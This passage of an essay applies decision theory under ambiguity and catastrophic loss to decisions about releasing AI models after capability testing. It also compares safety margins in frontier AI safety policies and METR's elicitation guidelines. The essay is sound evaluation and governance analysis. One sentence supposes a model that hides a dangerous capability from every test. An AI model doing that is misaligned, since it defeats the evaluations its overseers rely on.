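
If φ is a straight line, this is the same as averaging the priors. If φ is concave (curves downwards), the developer dislikes options whose expected utility depends heavily on which prior is right. Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager who hears different probabilities from different experts and has some view of each expert's credibility.

Suppose the developer puts 80% weight on the 0.1% group and 20% on the 20% group. The average prior is 4.1%, so a developer who is neutral about ambiguity clears the model. For constant aversion to ambiguity, φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion. The table shows the sure loss that would be as bad as clearing the model.

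| α, per $1 million | Sure loss equivalent to clearing | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | $41 million | Clear |
| 0.001 | $44 million | Clear |
| 0.01 | $83 million | Restrict |
| 0.1 | $184 million | Restrict |
| Unlimited (maxmin) | $200 million | Restrict |

The decision changes at an α of about 0.0026. The rule is less extreme than maxmin, but the developer now has to defend both α and the weights, and the weights are a prior over priors. This helps little if the original difficulty was that nobody could justify a prior.

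Minimax regret needs no weights. Leonard Savage proposed it in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has since argued for using it to choose medical treatments and public policies when the evidence is incomplete. An action's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best action, given the true p. If p is 20%, clearing has a regret of $150 million. If p is 0.1%, restricting has a regret of $49 million. The developer picks the action with the smaller maximum regret, which is restricting.

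When the range includes the threshold, the rule reduces to clearing the model if the midpoint of the range is below 5%. That happens after about 0.8 months of failed testing, half as long as under maxmin.

A common objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose p lies between 0.1% and 9%. Clearing has a maximum regret of $40 million and restricting has one of $49 million, so the developer clears. Now suppose the developer could also restrict the model and spend $12 million on a defensive product that would earn $300 million if the capability is present. At 9%, this third option has an expected loss of $35 million, which raises the regret of clearing to $55 million. At 0.1%, the third option has a regret of about $61 million. Restricting without the product still has a maximum regret of $49 million, so the developer now chooses that. Two developers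 with identical beliefs could therefore make opposite decisions because one considered more options, which would make the rule awkward for a regulator to enforce.

### The prior or the detection rate

The same rules apply to a whole testing plan. The table compares two developers. The first knows its detection rate is 1 per month but can only narrow p to between 0.1% and 20%. The second is confident that p is 10% but knows only that its detection rate is between 0.2 and 2 per month.

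| | Prior from 0.1% to 20% | Detection rate from 0.2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best stopping time at the lower value | 2.3 months | 27 months |
| Best stopping time at the higher value | 7.8 months | 3.8 months |
| Maxmin plan | 7.8 months | 27 months |
| Minimax-regret plan | 5.9 months | 18 months |
| Largest regret of the minimax-regret plan | $0.3 million | $1.3 million |

The detection rate has four times as much effect on the stopping time as the prior does, even though the prior varies by a factor of 200 and the rate by a factor of only 10. This is because the prior appears only inside a logarithm in the stopping formula, while the whole expression is divided by the detection rate.

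Mistakes about the detection rate are also more expensive than mistakes about p. A developer who stops at 2.3 months because it believes p is 0.1% has an expected loss $19 million above the best possible if p is really 20%. A developer who stops at 3.8 months because it believes its detection rate is 2 has an expected loss $42 million above the best possible if the rate is really 0.2. Overcaution costs much less, about $0.5 million for the first developer and $2 million for the second.

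Better elicitation methods also make disagreement over the prior less important. Raising the prior from 0.1% to 20% adds 5.5/a months to the search, where a is the detection rate. That is 28 months if a is 0.2, but less than 3 if a is 2.

Evaluators therefore have more to gain from measuring how quickly their methods find capabilities than from arguing over the prior. They can measure this by planting capabilities that are as hard to find as real ones and having several teams search for them in parallel. If the teams find 25 in 25 team-months, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 0.65 to 1.48 per month, and the best stopping time is between 5 and 10 months. No comparable experiment would narrow the prior for a new model as quickly.

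Measurement matters even more when waiting is expensive. If delay adds $5 million a month to the cost of testing, the developer with the uncertain prior still plans 3.8 months of tests under maxmin. The developer with the uncertain rate should restrict at once, because at a rate of 0.2 even the best testing plan has an expected loss of $62 million.

Info-gap theory, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts from a best estimate and an acceptable loss. The developer chooses the plan that keeps the loss acceptable for the largest possible error in the estimate. Suppose the developer estimates a detection rate of 1 and will accept an expected loss of $6 million. The most robust plan is to test for about 9.5 months, which keeps the loss within that limit if the rate is at least 0.7. If the developer will accept $10 million, the most robust plan is to test for about 45 months, which works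 for rates as low as 0.1.

Under this rule, then, a developer willing to accept a larger loss should test for longer. This looks odd, and it happens because the rule uses all the slack to protect against ever larger errors, however unlikely. The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich, the theory's best-known critic, argues that it is a worst-case rule applied around a single estimate, and that under severe uncertainty the estimate may be far from the truth. In the $6 million case, the plan fails if the rate is 0.2, and its robustness down to 0.7 doesn't help a developer who has no evidence that the rate is near 1. Maxmin at least requires the developer to state which rates it has ruled out.

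### Plans that a developer would abandon

A Bayesian who makes a good testing plan has no reason to change it later unless something unforeseen happens. Under some rules for handling ambiguity, a tester can have reason to change the plan even when nothing unforeseen happens.

When p is between 0.1% and 20%, the minimax-regret plan is to test for 5.9 months. If the developer has found nothing by then, it cannot recover the money it has spent. It should stop if the 0.1% group was right, and continue until 7.8 months if the 20% group was right. Stopping therefore has no regret in the first case and some in the second, so testing a little longer reduces the maximum regret. The developer tests for another 0.8 months, recalculates, and continues again. It ends up testing for 7.8 months, as it would under maxmin, instead of the 5.9 months it planned.

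Maxmin can cause the same trouble. *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors* (Riedel, 2009) extends dynamic programming to sets of priors. A working paper on the same theory, *Optimal Stopping under Ambiguity* (Riedel, 2007), has an example in which working backwards fails. Someone watches two moves, each either up or down. The chance of an up move is the same both times, but it could be 1/3 or 2/3. Stopping after one move gives a reward of 3 if it was up and 1 if it was down. Waiting for both gives a reward of 6 if they differ and nothing if they match.

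Suppose that stopping at the start pays 2.5. Committing to wait for both moves is worth 2.67 in the worst case, so it looks better than stopping at the start. But after an up move, stopping pays 3 and waiting is worth only 2 in the worst case, so the person would stop. Someone who foresees this values the first wait at 2.33, which is less than 2.5, and stops immediately.

This happens because the worst case changes. Before the first move, someone committed to waiting gets the same value under either prior. After an up move, the worst case is a 2/3 chance of another up move, and after a down move it is a 1/3 chance of an up move. Riedel's time-consistency condition rules out such problems by requiring the set of priors to be closed under pasting, meaning that if it contains two priors, it also contains the one that follows the first up to some moment and the second from then on. The two-move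 example fails this condition because the set has no prior with a 1/3 chance of going up on the first move and a 2/3 chance on the second.

When the condition holds, working backwards gives the best plan. At each step, the decision-maker compares stopping with the worst-case value of going on. The resulting plan is the same as if they had a single prior, the worst one for the problem. Riedel applies this to a driver looking for a parking space near a pier, who knows only that at least one space in a hundred is free. The driver should assume exactly one in a hundred and start looking 68 spaces before the pier.

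The maxmin plans in the table above are consistent over time for a simpler reason. The worst case is always the highest prior or the lowest detection rate, so the developer never wants to change the plan. According to *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019), however, a less pessimistic rule that takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases can be inconsistent over time even when the set satisfies Riedel's condition.

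A developer using such a rule can look for a plan that it would carry out. *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) requires that, at every moment before the planned end, stopping immediately looks worse than stopping at some later point in the plan, and selects the longest plan that meets this condition. For the developer minimizing regret, that plan lasts 7.8 months.

### When a free test looks harmful

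Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, assumes a single prior. With a set of priors, a test can make the developer less certain whatever its result, an effect called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with Good's theorem.

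Suppose a reliable register shows that 4% of models like this one have the dangerous capability. Clearing the model has an expected loss of $40 million, so the developer clears it. Someone then offers a free proxy test that flags half of all models, but nobody knows how a flag is related to the capability. The flagged half might contain all of the dangerous models or none of them. The probability that this model is dangerous is therefore anywhere from 0 to 8%, whether the test flags it or not.

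Under maxmin, the developer restricts the model after either result, because clearing it could now have an expected loss of $80 million. The free test replaced a $40 million expected loss with a certain cost of $50 million. A developer who foresees this would pay up to $10 million to avoid seeing the result.

*Can free evidence be bad?* works through a similar case with bets on marbles, and treats paying to avoid free evidence as a sign of a flaw in maxmin. The paper favours a more permissive rule that rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. This rule sometimes allows paying to avoid free evidence but never requires it. The rule is little help with a release decision, though. When p could be anywhere from 0 to 8%, neither clearing nor restricting is better at every value in that range, so the developer may do either.

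Riedel's condition also removes the conflict, but it requires the developer to ignore the 4% in the register, the one thing it knew for certain. Under the condition, the set of priors has to include one that gives a probability of 8% after either a flag or a clean result, and therefore 8% before the test too. The developer then restricts from the start, and the free test does no harm.

Here too, measuring the method's power helps more than a more elaborate decision rule. If the developer knows that the flagged half contains at least 62.5% of the dangerous models, the probability that a model is dangerous is between 5% and 8% after a flag and between 0 and 3% after a clean result. The developer then restricts a flagged model and clears an unflagged one. The expected loss is at most $40 million, so the free test can no longer leave the developer worse off.

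### Searching with the wrong prior

A developer may also have the wrong prior about which technique would expose a capability. The plan it thinks is most likely to detect the capability may then have a low chance of doing so.

*On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (Hong, 2025) proves that for almost any prior there is another whose best plan has a higher true detection probability at every moment. The proof finds this better prior by putting more weight on the object's real location, which searchers don't know, so they can't use the proof to choose a prior. If the object lies outside the area the prior covers, the true probability of finding it is zero. Hong's example is the first search model for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370.

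When experts disagree, search planners usually average their priors and find the best plan for the averaged prior. They could instead find the best plan for each expert's prior and average the plans. Hong shows that averaging the plans sometimes gives a higher true detection probability, although averaging the priors always looks better under the averaged prior.

Suppose a capability is present and only one of two techniques, a better scaffold or fine-tuning, will expose it, at a rate of 1 per month. One expert is 99% sure that the scaffold is the one that will work, and another thinks the two are equally likely. The developer trusts both experts equally and has six months.

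| Plan | Chance of a miss if a scaffold works | Chance of a miss if fine-tuning works |
|---|---|---|
| Average the experts' priors | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Average the experts' plans | 1.6% | 15.7% |
| Split the time equally | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Averaging the plans is better if the confident expert is right and much worse if that expert is wrong. An equal split is the maxmin plan and the only one of the three whose true detection probability the developer knows in advance.

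The choice of prior matters less in a long search. Hong also proves that the true detection probability of the subjectively best plan approaches 1 as effort grows, provided the prior doesn't exclude the true location and enough effort there would be certain to find the object. A vague prior therefore slows the search but doesn't ruin it. The second assumption fails for a capability that a model hides from every test.

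### Choosing the set

All of these rules except the smooth one replace the choice of a prior with the choice of a set of priors, which also takes judgment, such as whether the range should stop at 20% or 25%. Klibanoff and colleagues add that in maxmin the set mixes beliefs with attitudes. An outsider can't tell whether a developer that uses a wide range has poor information or has good information and is very cautious.

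How much the judgment matters depends on which limit is in doubt. Under maxmin, the lower limit on p has no effect. Doubling the upper limit from 20% to 40% lengthens the search by one month. Halving the lowest detection rate from 0.2 to 0.1 lengthens it by 20 months, from 27 to 47.

Critics of maxmin also say that a sufficiently pessimistic developer would restrict every model. A high upper limit on p isn't enough to cause this. Even if p could be 99%, about 7.5 months of failed tests would bring the worst case down to 5% if the detection rate were 1 per month. But if the developer can't rule out that p is 100%, no number of failed tests will change the worst case. Failed tests also won't change it if p is 10% and the detection rate could be zero. In either case, the developer restricts the model without testing it, and would do the same with every similar model until it had evidence that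 its methods can find a capability of this kind.

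## Catastrophic and unbounded losses

An unlimited loss also forces a developer to restrict every model without testing it, even if the developer knows both p and its detection rate exactly. As L grows, the clearing threshold B/L falls towards zero, but p(t) stays above zero however long the tests continue. If L is infinite, clearing the model has an infinite expected loss, so restricting it at a cost of $50 million is always better.

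When the loss is unbounded, a test that can miss the capability has no value, because every such test becomes worthless once the loss is large enough. The test with 80% sensitivity reaches that point at a loss of $2.3 billion, a test with 99.9% sensitivity at about $450 billion, and a test that misses one capability in a million at about $450 trillion. A perfect test would still be worth $45 million.

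An enormous loss doesn't have the same effect as an infinite one. At a known detection rate of 1 per month, the stopping time grows only with the logarithm of the loss, so testing first is cheaper than restricting at once until the loss reaches roughly 10²²² dollars. (With the uncertain rate used earlier, about $4 trillion is enough.)

The case for always restricting also depends on restriction working completely. If the safeguards have even a one-in-a-million chance of failing, restricting the model has an infinite expected loss too, and expected loss can no longer rank the two actions.

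Forgone benefits cause the same trouble. A restricted model might have prevented a catastrophe, perhaps by helping to design a vaccine. If that catastrophe would be infinitely bad, B is infinite as well, and the threshold B/L becomes infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Finite figures can cause almost as much trouble. A one-in-a-thousand chance that restriction lets a $1 trillion disaster happen adds $1 billion to B. If L is $1 billion, B is now larger than L, and the developer should clear the model even if it is certain the capability is present. A developer that counts remote catastrophes in L therefore has to count them in B too.

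### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that infinite losses can arise from ordinary learning with limited data, which is a reason not to dismiss them as a mathematical curiosity.

Weitzman, a Harvard economist, considers a society that consumes one unit today and an uncertain amount C in about two centuries, after climate damage. The poorer people are, the more they value an extra unit of consumption. In the standard utility function, that value is C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, and the value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The amount the society would give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is proportional to the expected value of C^(−η).

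Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. The average of C^(−η), the value of an extra unit, is then e^(−ημ + η²σ²/2). This average is finite because, as C approaches zero, the probability of ruin falls faster than C^(−η) rises.

But the society doesn't know σ. It has to estimate σ from a limited number of observations, so some uncertainty always remains. Averaging over that uncertainty turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two are almost identical in the middle, but the tail of the Student-t shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially, so the average value of an extra unit is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes the average finite. Weitzman proves a similar result for a wide range of starting distributions.

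Data from the middle of a distribution can barely constrain its tail. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) fits two probability distributions to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For 12°C or more, the thin-tailed distribution gives a probability of three in ten billion, and the fat-tailed one gives 0.8%.

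Weitzman doesn't believe that any society would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe. The theorem sets a minimum level of consumption that depends on how much the society values its own survival, and the amount the society would pay rises without limit as that value rises. In one of Weitzman's examples, a society that values survival at 1,000 times its annual consumption would give up about 83% of its consumption to eliminate a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 100 times annual consumption, which is closer to ordinary estimates of the value of one person's life, the same formula gives 33%.

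### The replies

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions are too narrow to cover many real risks. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), explains that the theorem requires a utility function that treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻²⁰, and no real society behaves like that.

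A fat tail doesn't always make the average loss infinite. Nordhaus shows that if the fat tail applies to consumption itself and not to its logarithm, the average can be finite, depending on how fat the tail is and how strongly people dislike risk (η). To measure the tail, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all economic disasters and 2.4 for the very worst, where a higher exponent means a thinner tail. With an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, and Weitzman uses 2. These data are useful evidence about wars and depressions, but they come from countries that survived and had neighbours to trade with.

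*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) puts an upper limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. In its simple model, warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. The thin-tailed and fat-tailed distributions both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C of warming. The table uses Pindyck's formulas with η = 2, and an extra unit without warming has a value of 1.

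| Warming at which the value stops rising | Average value, thin tail | Average value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a low limit, the thin-tailed distribution actually justifies more spending on prevention, because it puts more probability on moderate warming.

Weitzman had already answered this kind of objection in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and the 2011 article calls infinity "a side show". Adding a limit removes the infinity, but then the answer depends on where the limit is, and nobody has good evidence about that. In Pindyck's model, moving the limit from 10°C to 20°C hardly affects the thin-tailed result but raises the fat-tailed one by more than 60%.

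Pindyck and Nordhaus show that the infinite answer comes from an implausible assumption about preferences, and Weitzman shows that dropping the assumption doesn't produce a reliable finite answer. Nordhaus suggests a practical check, using building codes as an example. Planners work out how far from a fault to build if they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year. They then repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the recommended distance stops changing much, they don't need to know much about the extreme tail.

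### What carries over to a missed capability

Weitzman's point about limited data carries over well. Losses from AI incidents so far are far smaller than the catastrophes that most worry developers, so they are compatible with both thin and fat tails. (Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen risks that might be comparable to climate change, but thinks climate change more worrying.)

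Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagree about how to combine studies. Weitzman averaged 22 published distributions for the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objects that if the studies are partly independent evidence about one quantity, combining them should narrow the tail. Weitzman replies that they are mostly rival models, in which case the average keeps the wide tail of any model that might be right. A developer that averages experts' estimates of L must likewise decide whether to treat them as partly independent evidence or as rival models, and experts who have read the same few papers are hardly independent.

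The running example measures losses in dollars and weights every dollar equally, so the expected loss is infinite only if the losses have a very fat tail. The infinite aversion to ruin therefore does not automatically apply to this example.

Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem does not include the effects of policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to choosing a policy, however terrible they were. Likewise, L should include only the harm that clearing this model would add. If attackers can already get the same capability from another model, the worst case is possible whatever the developer decides.

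Whether the harm can be reversed also matters. Weitzman concedes that waiting to see how bad things get would be a reasonable climate policy if carbon dioxide left the air quickly, but about 70% of the excess would remain after a century without emissions, and about 40% after a thousand years. A developer that has kept a model's weights private can withdraw the model after the first signs of harm, but this helps little if the first sign is the catastrophe itself. Another reply to Weitzman, summarized on the website Stand-Up Economist, emphasizes that the oceans slow the arrival of extreme warming, but a cyberattack would have no similar delay.

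### Capping the loss

Suppose the loss from missing a dangerous capability is at least $1 billion and follows a Pareto distribution, the standard fat-tailed distribution. With an exponent of 1, the chance of a loss above $10 billion is one in ten, and the chance of one above $100 billion is one in a hundred. With an exponent of 0.5, these chances are about 32% and 10%. In both cases the expected loss is infinite unless the developer sets a cap, treating larger losses as impossible and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 100%.

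The table compares a cap of $100 billion with one of $10 trillion. The known detection rate is 1 per month. The uncertain rate has the gamma distribution used earlier, with a mean of 1 and a shape of 2.

| Tail exponent | Expected loss, lower cap then higher | Known rate: months to stop | Uncertain rate: months to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $2.7 billion, $3.0 billion | 8.0, 8.1 | 27, 28 |
| 1 | $4.7 billion, $9.2 billion | 8.5, 9.2 | 32, 41 |
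| 0.5 | $10 billion, $100 billion | 9.3, 11.6 | 43, 94 |

With a tail exponent of 1, raising the cap on losses a hundredfold roughly doubles the expected loss and adds about 0.7 months to the search at the known detection rate. With an exponent of 0.5, the expected loss rises tenfold, but the search lengthens by only 2.3 months. By Nordhaus's check, a developer who knows its detection rate doesn't need to know the cap precisely.

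This reassurance fails when the rate is uncertain, because the same two changes then add about nine months and more than four years, respectively. Averaging over an uncertain rate makes the chance of a miss fall as a power law instead of exponentially. Weitzman's theorem relies on the same effect, in which averaging over an unknown standard deviation turns a normal distribution into a Student-t.

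A higher cap also lowers the largest tolerable share of capable models that every available test would miss. With an exponent of 1, that share falls from 9.8% to 4.9%.

One could cap the loss at a defined worst case, such as the death of everyone alive. Weitzman puts the value of a statistical life in the United States at about $10 million, so eight billion lives come to $80 quadrillion. With an exponent of 1, the expected loss is about $18 billion, and the developer stops after 9.9 months at the known rate. With an exponent of 0.5, the expected loss is about $8.9 trillion. The developer then searches for 16 months at the known rate, but should restrict the model without testing it at the uncertain rate. The exponent therefore matters far more than the exact cap, but there is very little evidence about the exponent. This cap also leaves out future generations, whom Pindyck would include by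 using a multiple of the value of a life.

A worst case is easier to defend when the danger is narrower. If the claim is that a model can't help a specified actor break into one country's power grid, the loss from being wrong is at most the damage from losing that grid. But Weitzman warns that even when there is a physical limit, people may still disagree about how bad things would be at that limit.

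Society also has limited money for preventing finite losses. Pindyck imagines twelve possible catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of GDP to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of GDP. Estimating L for one danger in isolation can therefore justify a level of precaution that society could not afford for every danger.

### Bounded utility and tiny probabilities

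Unlike a cap at a worst case, which is a claim about what can happen, bounded utility is a claim that people's preferences make further losses hardly matter beyond some point. It guarantees a clearing threshold above zero even if the possible damage has no limit, and it explains why a society might do nothing about the very unlikely asteroid.

The objection is that people with such preferences become reckless near the bound. Suppose any loss above $1 trillion counts the same as a loss of $1 trillion. Someone choosing between a certain loss of $1 trillion and a 50% chance of losing $100 trillion would take the gamble, although its expected loss is 50 times as large. Avoiding this requires a bound well above any loss the decision could involve, and such a bound gives little protection from the sensitivity that Weitzman describes.

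Another way to avoid this problem is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. People do this constantly, as when a building code ignores earthquakes rarer than once a century. In the running example, a developer with a cutoff of 0.01% would clear the model after 7.0 months of failed elicitation at the known rate, even if the loss were infinite.

The rule's main weakness is that its cutoff ignores the size of the loss. Seven months is the best stopping time for a loss of $1 billion, but the cutoff would also end the search then for a loss of $1 trillion. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the risk. Two hundred separate dangers with a probability of 0.005% each are all below the cutoff, but together they have a probability of about 1%. A developer could bring almost any risk below the cutoff by dividing it into enough separate dangers, and an industry could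 do the same by releasing enough models.

Weitzman objects that small probabilities become less safe to ignore the more imprecise they are, because uncertainty about them makes the tail fat. Analysts tend to discard such probabilities as too speculative.

### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

The remaining option is to limit the probability of catastrophe rather than weigh catastrophe against cost. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes this for AI, drawing on other industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

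A regulator can set a limit of this kind without estimating L, so the limit works even if the loss is infinite. Suppose the regulator allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that a cleared model has the dangerous capability. At the known rate, the developer needs 11.6 months of failed tests. If only one miss in a hundred would lead to catastrophe and the regulator applies the limit to catastrophe instead, p(t) only has to fall to 0.01%. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend modelling the steps from a capability to the harm. They think companies now focus too much on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and too little on how likely that is.

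The table compares stopping times under the various ways out.

| Way out | Known rate | Uncertain rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of $10 trillion, exponent 1 | 9.2 months | 41 months |
| Cap at the value of all present lives, exponent 0.5 | 16 months | Restrict without testing |
| Ignore probabilities below 0.01%, infinite loss | 7.0 months | 65 months |
| Limit p(t) to one in a million | 11.6 months | Restrict without testing |

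In the bottom row, the developer with the uncertain rate would need about 55 years of failed tests, which would cost more than restricting the model.

A limit on the probability of catastrophe still implies a price for catastrophe. If a developer clears a model at a probability of one in a million when restricting it would cost $50 million, the implied loss is $50 trillion. If restricting another model costs only $5 million, the same limit implies a loss of $5 trillion. Under a fixed limit, the implied loss from the same catastrophe is therefore ten times larger when safeguards are ten times more expensive. Koessler and colleagues accept that whoever sets a limit has to decide how to weigh benefits, the cost of precautions and uncertainty. They see some value in debating this openly and in advance, since a company that has already built a model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable.

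A regulator can solve the problem of divided risks by defining which risks each limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but whether a launch met the limit no longer depended on how its risk was divided among the categories.

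A bigger weakness is that a limit is only as reliable as the risk estimate a company compares with it. Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates, and in the running example a developer could halve the required testing by claiming a detection rate of 2 instead of 1. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having different people estimate each step towards a biological attack so that nobody controls the total. They want limits on risk to inform decisions without determining them, because risk estimates are still unreliable. For now, companies would mainly use the limits to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards.

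Companies have been slow to adopt even this. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 10% on whether it stated its risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, and only because the company had said it hoped to improve the measurement of risks and benefits. The company got zero on whether its tolerance combined a numerical probability with a numerical severity.

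## Fixed safety margins compared with explicit optimization

A developer that hasn't put a number on its risk tolerance can still allow for error with a safety margin, which doesn't require estimating p or L when the results come in. Testers measure how capable the model is, add a fixed allowance for what they may have missed, and compare the total with the danger threshold. With a margin of 15x, measured in training compute as before, the developer would clear a model that tested 20x short of the threshold and restrict one that tested 10x short.

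### Margins in AI policies

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, set numerical margins. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), testers had to leave a sixfold buffer and use 1% of compute for elicitation. They also had to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or three months of improvements made after training. Davidson and colleagues also suggested their safety buffer in 2023.

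Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule in October 2024. Testers instead had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how much capability further scaling and research would add. Anthropic explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because such frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

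The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its lighter safeguards if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. The current version, in force since July 2026, has no numerical margin. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, but does not specify which tests should support it.

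OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated models, including Astra, as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Tests that fail to find a capability never bring its probability to zero, so in practice OpenAI must consider the capability ruled out at some probability above zero, which the framework doesn't give. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the separate policy it had used to assess Astra.

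Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds slightly below each critical capability level, to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes this buffer too small. It may also move a threshold that a model has already reached if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. Google assumes that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own testers do, so its tests have to be conservative. For AI research, it doesn't expect anyone to put in much more effort than Google does.

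The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign the EU's code of practice to use a safety margin. Each company chooses the size of its margin, but it must be appropriate for the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty: changes in the source of the risk, such as capabilities gained after the assessment; errors in the assessment, such as under-elicitation; and failed or bypassed safeguards. Before selling a model in the EU, a company must give the EU's AI Office details of its margins and describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

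### METR's stopping guideline

METR's evaluation guidelines combine a limited search with a safety margin to estimate what a model could do with moderate further elicitation, without requiring testers to do all of that elicitation.

The guidelines divide failures into three types. Spurious failures, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, are easy to fix and provide no evidence about the model's ability. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs are failures whose fix could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent might check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry could make it careless elsewhere.

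Testers start with a set of practice tasks. They can stop once they have fixed all the spurious failures and addressed every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important causes. They then run the model on separate test tasks. There they still fix spurious failures or count them as successes, but they count real failures as failures. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to check that each remaining failure is of a permitted type. Finally, the evaluators make the declaration described earlier, which covers both the margin and the result.

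METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. The limit of five causes also doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose each cause takes half a month to fix and the detection rate is 1 per month. The testers then stop after 2.5 months, when p is 0.9%. That is low enough to clear the model if a miss would cost $1 billion, but not $10 billion. Even at $1 billion, the plan has an expected loss of $13.0 million, compared with $5.7 million for the best plan. The safety margin has to cover whatever the shorter search misses.

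### The best margin

Let m be the margin and F(m) the probability that hidden headroom is no larger than m. The developer loses k for each unit by which it underestimates the model (headroom exceeds the margin) and 1 for each unit by which it overestimates the model (the margin exceeds headroom).

Raising the margin by a small amount saves k per unit with probability 1 − F(m) and costs 1 per unit with probability F(m). At the best margin these are equal:

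k(1 − F(m)) = F(m), so F(m) = k/(k + 1).

The best margin is a quantile of headroom. If underestimating headroom causes 99 times as much loss as overestimating it by the same amount, the developer should set the margin at the 99th percentile. Retailers use the same formula to decide how much stock to order when running out costs more than having some left over.

The table uses the log-normal distribution from the discussion of priors, with a median headroom of 3x.

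| k | Best margin if log standard deviation is 1 | Best margin if it is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 16x | 35x |
| 99 | 31x | 98x |
| 999 | 66x | 309x |

When k is 99 and the log standard deviation is 1, raising k to 999 roughly doubles the margin, while raising the log standard deviation to 1.5 more than triples it. Better data on how much past gains have varied could therefore matter more than agreement on the exact loss from a miss.

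The derivation assumes that losses are linear in the size of the error, but the running example has an all-or-nothing loss. Underestimating the model costs nothing unless its headroom takes it past the danger threshold, in which case it costs the full $1 billion. The formula still works here. Clearing a dangerous model costs $950 million more than the right action, and failing to clear a safe one costs $50 million more, so k is 19 and the best margin is the 95th percentile, about 16x. A developer who instead calculates p and compares it with the 5% clearing threshold would clear the same models.

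A fixed margin can be as good as explicit optimization if it comes from an earlier optimization whose inputs haven't changed. A margin set at a quantile of headroom will be too small if harm grows faster than the size of the error, because the quantile depends only on how often headroom exceeds the margin, not how far.

### What goes wrong with a fixed number

Every margin implies a value for k, even if nobody chose one. If headroom has a median of 3x and a log standard deviation of 1, Anthropic's old sixfold buffer falls at the 76th percentile of headroom. It would be the best margin only if k were about 3, meaning that underestimating a model is about three times as bad as overestimating it. Anthropic may have expected less headroom, or relied on frequent retesting to catch its mistakes, but an outsider can't tell from the size of the buffer.

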